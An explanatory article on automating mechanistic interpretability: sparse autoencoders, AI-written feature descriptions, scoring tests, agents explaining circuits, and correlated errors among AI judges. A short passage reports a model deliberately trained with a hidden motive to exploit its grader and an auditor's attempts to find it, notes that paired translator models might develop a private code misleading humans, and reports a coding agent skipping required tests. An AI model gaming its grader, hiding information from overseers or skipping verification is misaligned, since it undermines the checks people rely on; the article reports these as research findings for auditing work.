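# Cataloguing a Neural Network with Many AI Copies, and Whether the Result Is Understanding

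## The plan to catalogue every feature and circuit

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. People choose its overall layout, and an automatic training procedure then sets the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine what it does. Nobody can explain in detail how the large networks behind today's chatbots arrive at their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain this by identifying what the individual parts of a trained network do and how they fit together.

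One proposal is to have AI do most of the cataloguing. Very many copies of an AI model would each take a small piece of a network, describe what that piece does and test the description, until they had covered every part and every connection that matters. Each catalogue entry would describe one part and give the evidence for that description. A large network might need billions of entries. No person could read them all, and quite possibly no single AI copy could consider them all at once either.

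### Weights, neurons and activations

A network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total. A common rule is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation. Activations change with the input, while weights stay fixed after training. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, whose number is the usual measure of its size.

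Training makes a tiny change to each weight in whichever direction would have improved the last few answers, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody decides what a particular neuron will stand for. Programmers writing ordinary software name the variables and may leave comments, but training produces only numbers. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, described the process to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) as "sort of growing it". By contrast, the engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could have given the exact meaning of every number in it, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from the website of a book that warns about advanced AI.

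Researchers can read every parameter of a model and record every activation, which is more than any neuroscientist can do with a brain. But as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) points out, these numbers are little help in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in 2025 that researchers know exactly what happens at the mathematical level but don't know what it means. He acknowledged that it may be too complex for people ever to understand fully.

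### Features, circuits and superposition

Chris Olah led interpretability work at OpenAI before he helped start the AI company Anthropic. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he compared a neuron to a variable in a computer program and the weights to the program's code. Anyone who wants to read the code must first know what the variables store.

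A feature is a direction or pattern in the network's activity that stands for one recognisable thing, such as a curve, a language or a famous person. A circuit is a set of features, together with the weighted connections between them, that carries out one piece of computation. Olah's favourite example comes from the image classifier InceptionV1, in which one pathway detects left-facing dog heads and another detects right-facing ones. Each pathway suppresses the other, since a head can only face one way, and the network then combines the two into a detector that works for either. Language models have circuits too. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with a "capital" feature activates "Austin".

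For some small circuits the evidence is very good. Olah and his colleagues could start from a network with every weight at zero, write in the weights by hand, and reproduce what the original circuit did. They could also insert the handmade circuit into the original network.

In the image networks of that period, a feature was often a single neuron, so researchers could go through the neurons one at a time. That mostly fails in language models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that most of the neurons his company examined in these models responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in networks small enough to check completely.

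A case with two neurons and three features shows the trick. Treat the two activations as a point on a flat sheet, and give each feature an arrow on that sheet, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart:

- feature A points along (1, 0)
- feature B points along (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C points along (−0.5, −0.87)

The model stores features by multiplying each feature's arrow by its strength and adding the results. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored point by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, adds the two products and applies the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues write the whole operation as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the strengths of the features, W holds the arrows and b is an adjustable offset, here zero.

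If only A is present, at strength 1, the stored point is (1, 0), and the raw readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of B and C. The ReLU turns the two negative readings into zero, so two neurons give the right answer for all three features. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the point is (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read 0.5, half the correct value. So the arrangement works well only when features rarely occur together, and the experiments found this too. With five features and two neurons, a network whose features were often active kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it represented more of them. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of this work, reports that toy networks fit as many as eight features into three neurons. It also passes on a warning not to expect such neat geometry in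 a large model.

The example also shows why looking at single neurons misleads. The first neuron's value is −0.5 both when only B is present and when only C is present, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from that neuron alone.

The main tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list of candidates. Amodei reported in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic had used the method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One stood for literal or figurative hedging or hesitating, and another for genres of music that express discontent. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more features. If so, the 30 million were at most 3 per cent of the model's features, and the connections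 between features would still have to be listed.

### How the plan took shape

People proposed describing an entire network before they proposed having AI do it. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) reported that Olah pictured something like a compiler run in reverse, which would turn a network into code that people could read. The code might be as big as the entire Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network, and people could produce it with enough work, up to inspecting every neuron. Hubinger stressed that this was his own interpretation of Olah. He also suggested that an overseer with AI assistance might be able to follow models whose concepts are too alien for an unaided human.

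In the 2021 interview, Olah said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. A model with 200 billion parameters could be divided into four million pieces of that size.

Olah thought that if the stakes were high enough, having 1,000 people systematically audit a network didn't seem "entirely crazy". His interviewer asked why not 10,000 or 100,000. Olah agreed, and pointed to how many people must already work on internet security. On the figures above, 1,000 people would have 4,000 pieces each and 100,000 people would have 40 each, which starts to seem manageable. But the plan is harder than this calculation suggests, because networks don't come divided into tidy pieces, and the 50,000-parameter circuit was in an image model, where superposition is less of a problem.

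Olah put more hope in shrinking the work than in adding workers. Features seemed to get crisper as models got stronger, and circuits often repeated the same pattern with small variations, which made the analysis of curve detectors 50 times simpler. He also expected larger structures, comparable to tissues or organs, that would help researchers decide where to look closely. He considered automation "a good fallback" but not his favourite option, partly as a matter of taste, since he liked the thought of humans understanding things. He was also nervous about building immature ideas from AI alignment on top of immature ideas about circuits.

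Two years later, *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gave more attention to automation, treating it as a separate route to understanding large models, alongside the search for larger-scale structure. The structural route relies on features coming in families. If a model has a neuron for each of many words in each of several languages, a person can understand the whole family as "word X in language Y" without examining every neuron. Olah compared this with a large database, which can make sense despite its many entries because it is organised. The automated route relies on AI's rapid progress, because researchers might keep pace by using the systems they study. Olah was still reluctant, partly on aesthetic grounds (he mentioned the computer proof of the four-colour theorem) and partly because people would have to trust one AI to audit another. He also noted that the automated methods he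 knew of would still require solving superposition first.

Finding structure reduces the amount people have to understand, whereas automation only adds workers to get through it. AI copies could therefore finish the catalogue and still leave more in it than anyone can understand. Researchers could combine the two approaches, and AI copies might well be good at spotting families of features, but the plan to catalogue everything with them relies mostly on extra labour.

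Part of the plan is already under way. By 2025, as Amodei wrote, Anthropic was using an AI system to label the features that its sparse autoencoders found. Work on circuits was further behind. Researchers had traced a small number by hand, expected there to be millions, and were working on ways to automate the search.

### The proposal in three claims

As a definite proposal, the plan comes to this:

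1. Every part of a network that matters has a description that an AI copy can find and test.
2. The copies can produce these descriptions in parallel, each working on its own piece.
3. People or AI systems can use the collection to answer questions about the network, although nobody holds all of it in mind.

The proposal in this form combines the 2019 picture of a complete translation, the later turn to automation, and a hope about decomposition that is common in much of the field. No single text seems to put forward all three.

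The evidence that every part has a description is strong for small circuits and much weaker for whole models. A description can also be true but too loose. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue between researchers, one participant gives the example of a neuron that fires on French text. Models contain several such neurons, and they can't all be doing the same thing, so "detects French" probably leaves out much of what makes each one useful to the model. An AI copy could write millions of descriptions this loose without adding much to anyone's understanding.

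Parallel work looks easier to defend, because every worker can have an exact duplicate of the network under study, which no anatomist ever had of an animal. OpenAI's Microscope website is a modest precedent. It let researchers look up any neuron in certain image models, so one organisation did the work once and everyone else could refer to it. The difficulty is checking the entries, because if people have to review each one, their reviewing speed limits the work and extra AI copies don't help. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* says that its case for automating interpretability rests on the possibility of verifying progress automatically. It also predicts that inventing new approaches to interpretability would take AI systems able to handle tasks of 40 to 1,000 hours. Filling in entries by a known method is less demanding, but it assumes that the method is good enough.

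The claim that the catalogue would be usable has the least evidence, since nobody has had a complete catalogue of a large model to try. Supporters hope that a network breaks down into features people can think about one at a time, which would let them reason about the model, as Elhage and colleagues put it, "without fitting the whole thing in our heads". Olah compared this to medicine in 2021, saying that a doctor treating a heart problem doesn't have to analyse the foot. Critics doubt that networks break down this way. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* describes them as complex systems, whose behaviour comes from many weak interactions between huge numbers of components. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following each molecule. If that comparison holds, every entry could be correct and the catalogue could still be nearly useless for predicting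 what the model will do next.

Even if all three claims hold and the catalogue exists, people may not understand the network. In Olah's most hopeful scenario, people understand everything that happens inside a powerful AI and become smarter as a result. A catalogue that nobody can take in doesn't obviously give people that understanding, unless a group, or a group together with its records, can understand something that no member understands.

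The other question is whether a catalogue could support a trustworthy safety check even if nobody understood the network it described. Much of the interest in complete catalogues comes from the hope of enumerative safety, which means showing that a model lacks some dangerous behaviour by checking all its features and circuits. A company deciding whether to release a model may not care who understands it, as long as the check is trustworthy and finds nothing.

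## How AI copies would describe, test and check the entries

A catalogue can only support a safety check if its entries are correct. A description can sound convincing and still be wrong, so each entry needs to be tested against the network. Researchers usually record when a feature is active, have a language model guess what the feature stands for, and measure how well the guess predicts the feature's activity on new text. They then change the feature to see whether the network's behaviour changes as the guess implies.

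### Proposing a description

Researchers first run the network over a large body of text and record how active the feature is at every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. They keep the excerpts on which the feature was most active. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, drew their excerpts from about a million chatbot conversations and a 10-billion-token sample of web text. The features they described were single neurons, but the procedure is much the same for features from a sparse autoencoder.

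A language model then reads ten to twenty of these excerpts, with the most active tokens marked, and writes a short description of what they have in common. Its first description is often poor. In one of Transluce's examples, the excerpts included a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian answer about data sets and an Italian sentence about dark matter. The model's five attempts at a description were quite different. In one, it proposed that the neuron responds to terms from technical information or official documentation. In another, it identified the marked tokens as word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB".

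### Predicting activity on unseen text

Simulation is the most direct way to choose between such guesses. A second model gets the description but not the feature's recorded activity. It reads new text and predicts how active the feature is on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the description is "deadlines for submissions" and the text is "Submissions are due September 1st", the model should predict high values for most of the sentence. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded activity, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means the prediction is useless. In the Transluce example, the description about word fragments scored 0.86 and the one about official documentation scored 0.01.

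Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of computing. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests that need less and use yes-or-no answers. In detection, the model reads whole excerpts and picks out those in which the feature is active. In fuzzing, it reads excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. Fuzzing is useful because detection doesn't check whether a description identifies the right word within an excerpt. Neither test gives much information about how strongly the feature responds.

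The results depend heavily on what the model has to describe. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used only its own descriptions to judge which of 20 new excerpts activated each neuron. Ten did, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 56.5 per cent of the time on average for an ordinary small network, and 86.6 per cent for a network designed so that only a few neurons are active at once. The same model wrote the descriptions in both cases, so the improvement came from neurons that were easier to describe.

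An entry with a high score can still be wrong in several ways. The model is usually shown only the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly, but much of the feature's effect may come from moderate activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that scores fell significantly when the test used only randomly chosen text instead of a mixture of random and top excerpts. Choi and colleagues also found behaviours that depended on neurons at activity levels their descriptions didn't cover.

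The comparison text also matters. Suppose a feature responds only to informal French, and every test excerpt that doesn't activate it is in English. The description "French text" would then sort every excerpt correctly, and only a test that included formal French would expose the mistake.

### Good scores from networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reported a more awkward problem in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models ranging from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the random networks, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a version of Llama 3.1 describe the features and take the fuzzing test.

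In the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers fed a trained network fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell to near chance, so the test does detect something other than learning.

The likely explanation is that text has a lot of structure, and random weights preserve much of it. A given word enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and "active on the word 'because'" may accurately describe it. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In trained networks it spread more in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks, the features stayed tied to one or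 a few tokens.

A good score for a catalogue entry shows only that the description predicts the feature's activity. The feature may not result from training, and the network may not use it. The average score over millions of entries could be very high because most of them describe single words. Heap and colleagues recommend running the same routine on a randomised copy of the network, which would at least show how much of a good average doesn't depend on training.

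### Changing the feature

Researchers test whether the network uses a feature by raising or lowering the feature's activation while the network is running and looking at the output. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, tried this on a feature they had interpreted as Spanish or Hispanic language and culture in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. Normally the model continued "Hello, my name is" with Michael, a student at the University of Iowa. With the feature strongly amplified, it continued with Carlos, who was going to study at the University of Costa Rica. This is much better evidence than a good prediction score, because the change in the output matches the description.

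Changing a feature and observing the model's behaviour still isn't conclusive. Pushing a feature far beyond its normal range shows what it can do, which may differ from what it ordinarily does. Suppressing a feature can also change behaviour by damaging the model. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando checked for this when they suppressed a feature related to explosives in a version of Gemma that follows instructions. The model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request, but it still refused an unrelated illicit one and answered harmless questions normally. They demonstrated this on a handful of prompts, and a catalogue would need a similar check for every entry that matters.

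### Two complete passes, in 2023 and 2024

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI made the first attempt on a whole language model in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 proposed descriptions for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and simulated the neurons from them. Few of the descriptions scored high, probably in part because superposition leaves many neurons without a short, accurate description.

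Transluce's 2024 project covered all 458,752 neurons in the main processing layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer and much more capable model. Choi and colleagues improved on the OpenAI method mainly by generating 25 descriptions for each neuron and keeping the one with the best score, and by training small models to do the describing and simulating. That brought the cost down to about 4.6 cents per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model.

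On average, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 and descriptions written by people scored 0.55. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic descriptions, because each was the best of 25 attempts, chosen using the same kind of score. A correlation of 0.61 means that the predictions account for little more than a third of the variation in activity. By the end of 2024, AI had nevertheless written an entry for every one of these neurons in a useful model, at a price that a university department could afford. Because of superposition, however, listing every neuron does not identify all the model's features.

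### Agents that run their own experiments

In these projects, a model wrote descriptions and a fixed procedure scored them. The 2026 work gives more of the job to agents, which are AI models that can run code, look at the results and decide what to try next.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent starts from an ordinary one-shot description and maintains several rival descriptions. For each one, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that shouldn't, runs them through the network and records the feature's activity. It then ranks the rivals on seven measures, which are detection, a version of fuzzing, two statistics that compare the feature's activity on the two sets of prompts, a comparison of the description's wording with that of the examples, and two language model ratings of how well the description fits. The agent looks at where the leading description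 did worst, revises it and tests again.

One feature shows why this can help. Its one-shot description was about knowledge and understanding of technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the feature mainly responded to informal French, in conversations that happened to be about technology. The original description missed the French but still scored 0.89 out of 1 on detection. The error showed up when the agent wrote new prompts to fit that description and they activated the feature no more than the controls did. Prompts written for the best revised description activated it far more strongly than the controls.

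The headline result is less convincing evidence than the individual cases. A revised description ranked first for 79 per cent of features when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64 per cent with GPT-4o mini. However, each comparison included one original description and up to four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80 per cent of the time by chance. So the figures for Gemini and Claude are about what chance would give, and with GPT-4o mini the original ranked first nearly twice as often as expected by chance.

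OpenAI researchers spent about a day analysing a small network by hand and identified four important neurons that help it close quotation marks in Python code. A related tool by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, which searches for features that distinguish one group of prompts from another, found two of the four in under two minutes.

The catalogue also needs entries for circuits, which are harder to describe than features. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small circuits with 163 components in total. The circuits came from networks that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting, so Khan and colleagues could look up the right answers. The agent received a circuit already marked out and a few examples of the network's inputs and outputs.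 For each component, it made observations, proposed a role and designed an experiment to test the proposal. If the experiment refuted the proposal, the agent could try again, for up to three rounds. It then had to work out what the whole circuit did.

| Model running the agent | Correct type of role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Circuits correctly explained | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
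| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The three stronger models nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but about half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that worked but designed weaker experiments. Removing the testing stage cut the share of circuits that Gemini explained correctly from 83 to 69 per cent.

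Agents may also skip the test when they aren't required to run it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without the prescribed stages. It identified the circuit's overall task as often as the structured agent did, but ran an intervention in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the answer from the examples without loading the network. Those answers may be right, but they aren't evidence of what the components do.

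These circuits average about two components each, so they are far smaller than anything in a commercial model. The researchers also ran a harder test on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had explained the small circuits best, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for a cause of it. Success on small, known circuits may therefore be a poor predictor of how an agent will do on a real one.

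### Translating activity into sentences and back

Natural language autoencoders describe the network's whole activity at one token in one text, rather than one feature across many texts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two additional copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of activations into a few paragraphs of English, and the other turns the English back into activations. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activations are close to the original ones.

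This gives a round-trip test. If the activations survive translation into English and back, the English must contain much of the information in them. The researchers score it as

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Always guessing the average activation would give a score of 0, and a perfect score is 1. Their systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation was lost.

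The two translators start as copies of the same model and train together, so they could develop a private code that misleads human readers. To check, the researchers paraphrased the English, shuffled its points and translated it into French before reconstructing the activations. The scores dropped only slightly, which suggests the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested the descriptions by editing them. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, the description mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with the related words. They then turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activity. At a high enough strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and mostly chose "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time and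 some of the lines were odd.

The method has already helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translations indicated that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language, often well before it switched. This led the researchers to training examples whose questions had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language.

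Anthropic also tried the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor that used the translations found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without seeing the training data. Without the translations, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The translations helped, but the auditor still missed the motive in most attempts. When translators were trained on a later layer of the same model, their translations included some of its odd habits but not the motive behind them.

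The translations also contain false statements. In the rhyme example, one translation quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting true statements worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true. False statements remained about as common throughout training even as the round-trip score improved, so a good score for a whole translation doesn't show that every statement in it is true.

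The translations could also invent claims about the model's unspoken reasoning, which a reader couldn't check against the original text as they could an invented quotation. Producing them takes a lot of computation, about 500 tokens of English for every token examined. They seem best suited to suggesting what to investigate. They don't identify the circuits that produced the activity, so a catalogue would still need entries for those circuits.

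### How long the labour would take

Sheer labour is probably not the main obstacle. A rough estimate needs three assumptions:

- The catalogue has 34 million entries, the size of the largest dictionary of features that Anthropic trained for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.
- Each entry takes one agent ten minutes, which is a guess.
- 30,000 agents work at once, the number that Anthropic reported running in September 2026.

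The work would take 5.7 million hours in total. That is 189 hours, or about 8 days, for each of 30,000 agents. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 2,800 years.

Describing a single feature may take less than ten minutes. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent, running on GPT-4o mini, took 176 seconds and cost 0.6 cents per feature. At that rate, the 34 million entries would take just over two days and cost about $200,000. With GPT-5.4, which they estimate would cost 12 cents per feature, the total would be about $4 million. Their experiments used small networks, though, and running the tests on a large commercial model would cost more.

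The number of entries is much more uncertain. At ten minutes each, the billion features that Amodei suspected even in a small model would take the 30,000 agents about 230 days. If each of the 34 million features also had 100 connections that deserved an entry (an invented figure), those entries would take more than two years. And 34 million is only the number of features that one method found. Existing methods miss some features and can find different ones when rerun. A rich company could still finish the work with these larger numbers, though the entries might not be correct.

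### Why a thousand copies don't count as a thousand judges

The obvious way to check so many entries is to have other AI copies review them. Approval by 1,000 copies would be overwhelming evidence if each copy made its mistakes independently. But the copies have the same weights and training, so an excerpt that misleads one will probably mislead many others. This is a problem even if all the copies are honest.

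A standard formula from statistics shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that every judge's errors have the same variance v, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The average of n judges then has variance

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

For independent judges, r is 0 and the variance is simply v ÷ n. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable:

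n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 judges and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent judges is 1,000 ÷ 200.8, or about 5. Ten judges with the same correlation are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, so the other 990 add only about 1.4. Adding more copies can never raise the effective number above 1 divided by the correlation, which is 5 in this case.

Several groups have recently measured these correlations between language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts.

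| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*, models and prompts combined | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In Kohli's experiment, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1 per cent of those unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02 per cent if the judges had been independent. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the effective number of independent judges was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80 per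 cent of people agreed.

Hossain and colleagues came closest to testing AI copies when they compared two judges they had trained from the same model in the same way, changing only the random seed. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, so however many such judges were used, they would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. Exact copies would presumably make even more similar errors.

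None of these experiments involved descriptions of features. Unlike most panels of judges, the copies can check when a feature is active against the network's recorded activity, so they don't need to vote on it. Extra copies are useful for generating candidate descriptions when the highest-scoring one is kept, as in Transluce's choice of the best of 25. But the copies' shared blind spots can still cause errors in the catalogue. They may all miss the right description, or write test prompts that leave out the same revealing case, such as formal French. They may also make the same mistake when they judge whether a model's behaviour has changed as predicted.

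### Using different models, causal tests and human samples

One remedy is to use different models, but the evidence on how much this helps is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference, 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the most alike pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from rival companies. Hossain and colleagues had more success by mixing strong and weak models. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. Weaker judges may add independent evidence, but they also make more mistakes, and the mixed panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for a simple majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok.

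Causal tests are more promising because their evidence comes from the network rather than from another copy's opinion. A thousand copies may agree that a feature stands for Spanish, but amplifying the feature shows whether it makes the model write Spanish. This makes the results of Khan and colleagues more worrying, because their agents were worst at designing and running such tests. An organisation building a catalogue would have to record whether each test had actually run, and leave the entry open if it hadn't.

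People can also check a random sample. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and identify the mistakes they share. Researchers already do this on a small scale. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues graded 186 translations by hand and agreed with their automatic grader on 97 per cent of them.

The sample doesn't have to grow with the catalogue. If people checked 3,000 randomly chosen entries and found no mistakes, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one entry in 1,000 was wrong. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 500 hours, or a few weeks for a small team. But an error rate of one in 1,000 would still allow up to 34,000 wrong entries in a catalogue of 34 million, and the checkers wouldn't know which ones they were.

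## From a list of parts to an account of the whole

Even if every entry in the catalogue is correct, the catalogue could leave out much of what the network does, or list every feature without explaining how the features work together. A catalogue that did explain this might still be too large for anyone to see what it implies about the network as a whole. More AI copies help with some of these problems much more than with others.

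### Activity without an entry

A sparse autoencoder learns a list of features, which researchers call its dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on activity from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The sum of the active features reproduced at least 65 per cent of the variation in this activity, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. Researchers can calculate the unexplained part exactly, but only as a list of numbers, the same form as the original activity.

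About 65 per cent of the 34 million features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million. Describing only those would take less labour than the earlier estimate suggested, but the catalogue would also cover less.

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, and dozens of streets in many of them. Yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. The other boroughs were probably mentioned too rarely to get their own features. The researchers counted how often various chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appeared in text, and found that larger dictionaries had features for rarer things. If that pattern holds, a concept that turns up once in a billion tokens would get its own feature only in a dictionary with about a billion working features, more than 80 times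 as many as the largest one had.

A concept can be present in the model's activity without having its own feature. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and one for New York State would together pick out New York City. But neither feature's catalogue entry would mention New York City, so a reader looking for it would have to know which entries to combine.

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. Finding all the features in every layer with their methods would have taken much more computing than training the model. Some features may also be spread over several layers, and an autoencoder trained on one layer can capture only part of them. AI copies can't supply the missing features by writing descriptions faster, because they describe only features that an autoencoder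 has already found.

### Different dictionaries for the same network

Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. The million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one San Francisco feature, which split into two features in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. If splitting were the only difference, a larger dictionary would simply describe the same concepts in more detail.

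In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is the only correct set (unique), leaves nothing out (complete) and contains nothing that breaks down into simpler features (atomic). To test for completeness, they trained eight dictionaries on the small model GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionary had been missing that information. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure" with no counterpart in the 768-feature one. Other features made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already covered.

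To test whether features were atomic, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 features of a dictionary. It broke many of them down into recognisable pieces. The feature for Albert Einstein split into science, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The breakdown was only approximate, accounting for 55 per cent of the variation in the features. But when GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of the pieces, it picked the original feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

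Training can lead a large dictionary to contain compounds like this. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe any coloured shape by activating two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so it can describe the same shape by activating only "blue square". Training rewards an autoencoder for using few active features, so one with room for nine may learn the combinations, even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately. Every entry in the resulting catalogue would be true, but there would be no entry for blue on its own.

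Chance also affects the result. An autoencoder starts training from random numbers, and Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those numbers. They paired each feature in one dictionary with its closest match in another, and counted the pair as shared if the two were closely aligned both in what activates them and in what they add to the reconstruction. The share was 42 per cent for the small model Pythia 160M and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

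Many of the features that appeared in only one dictionary had good descriptions. One, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87 out of 1 on detection. So an entry can pass its tests and still describe something that a second run of the same method wouldn't find.

It's hard to know how far this applies to the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They used an older design that Paulo and Belrose found more stable than the newer ones. But the overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and the largest Claude dictionary had 256 times as many features as the one for Llama.

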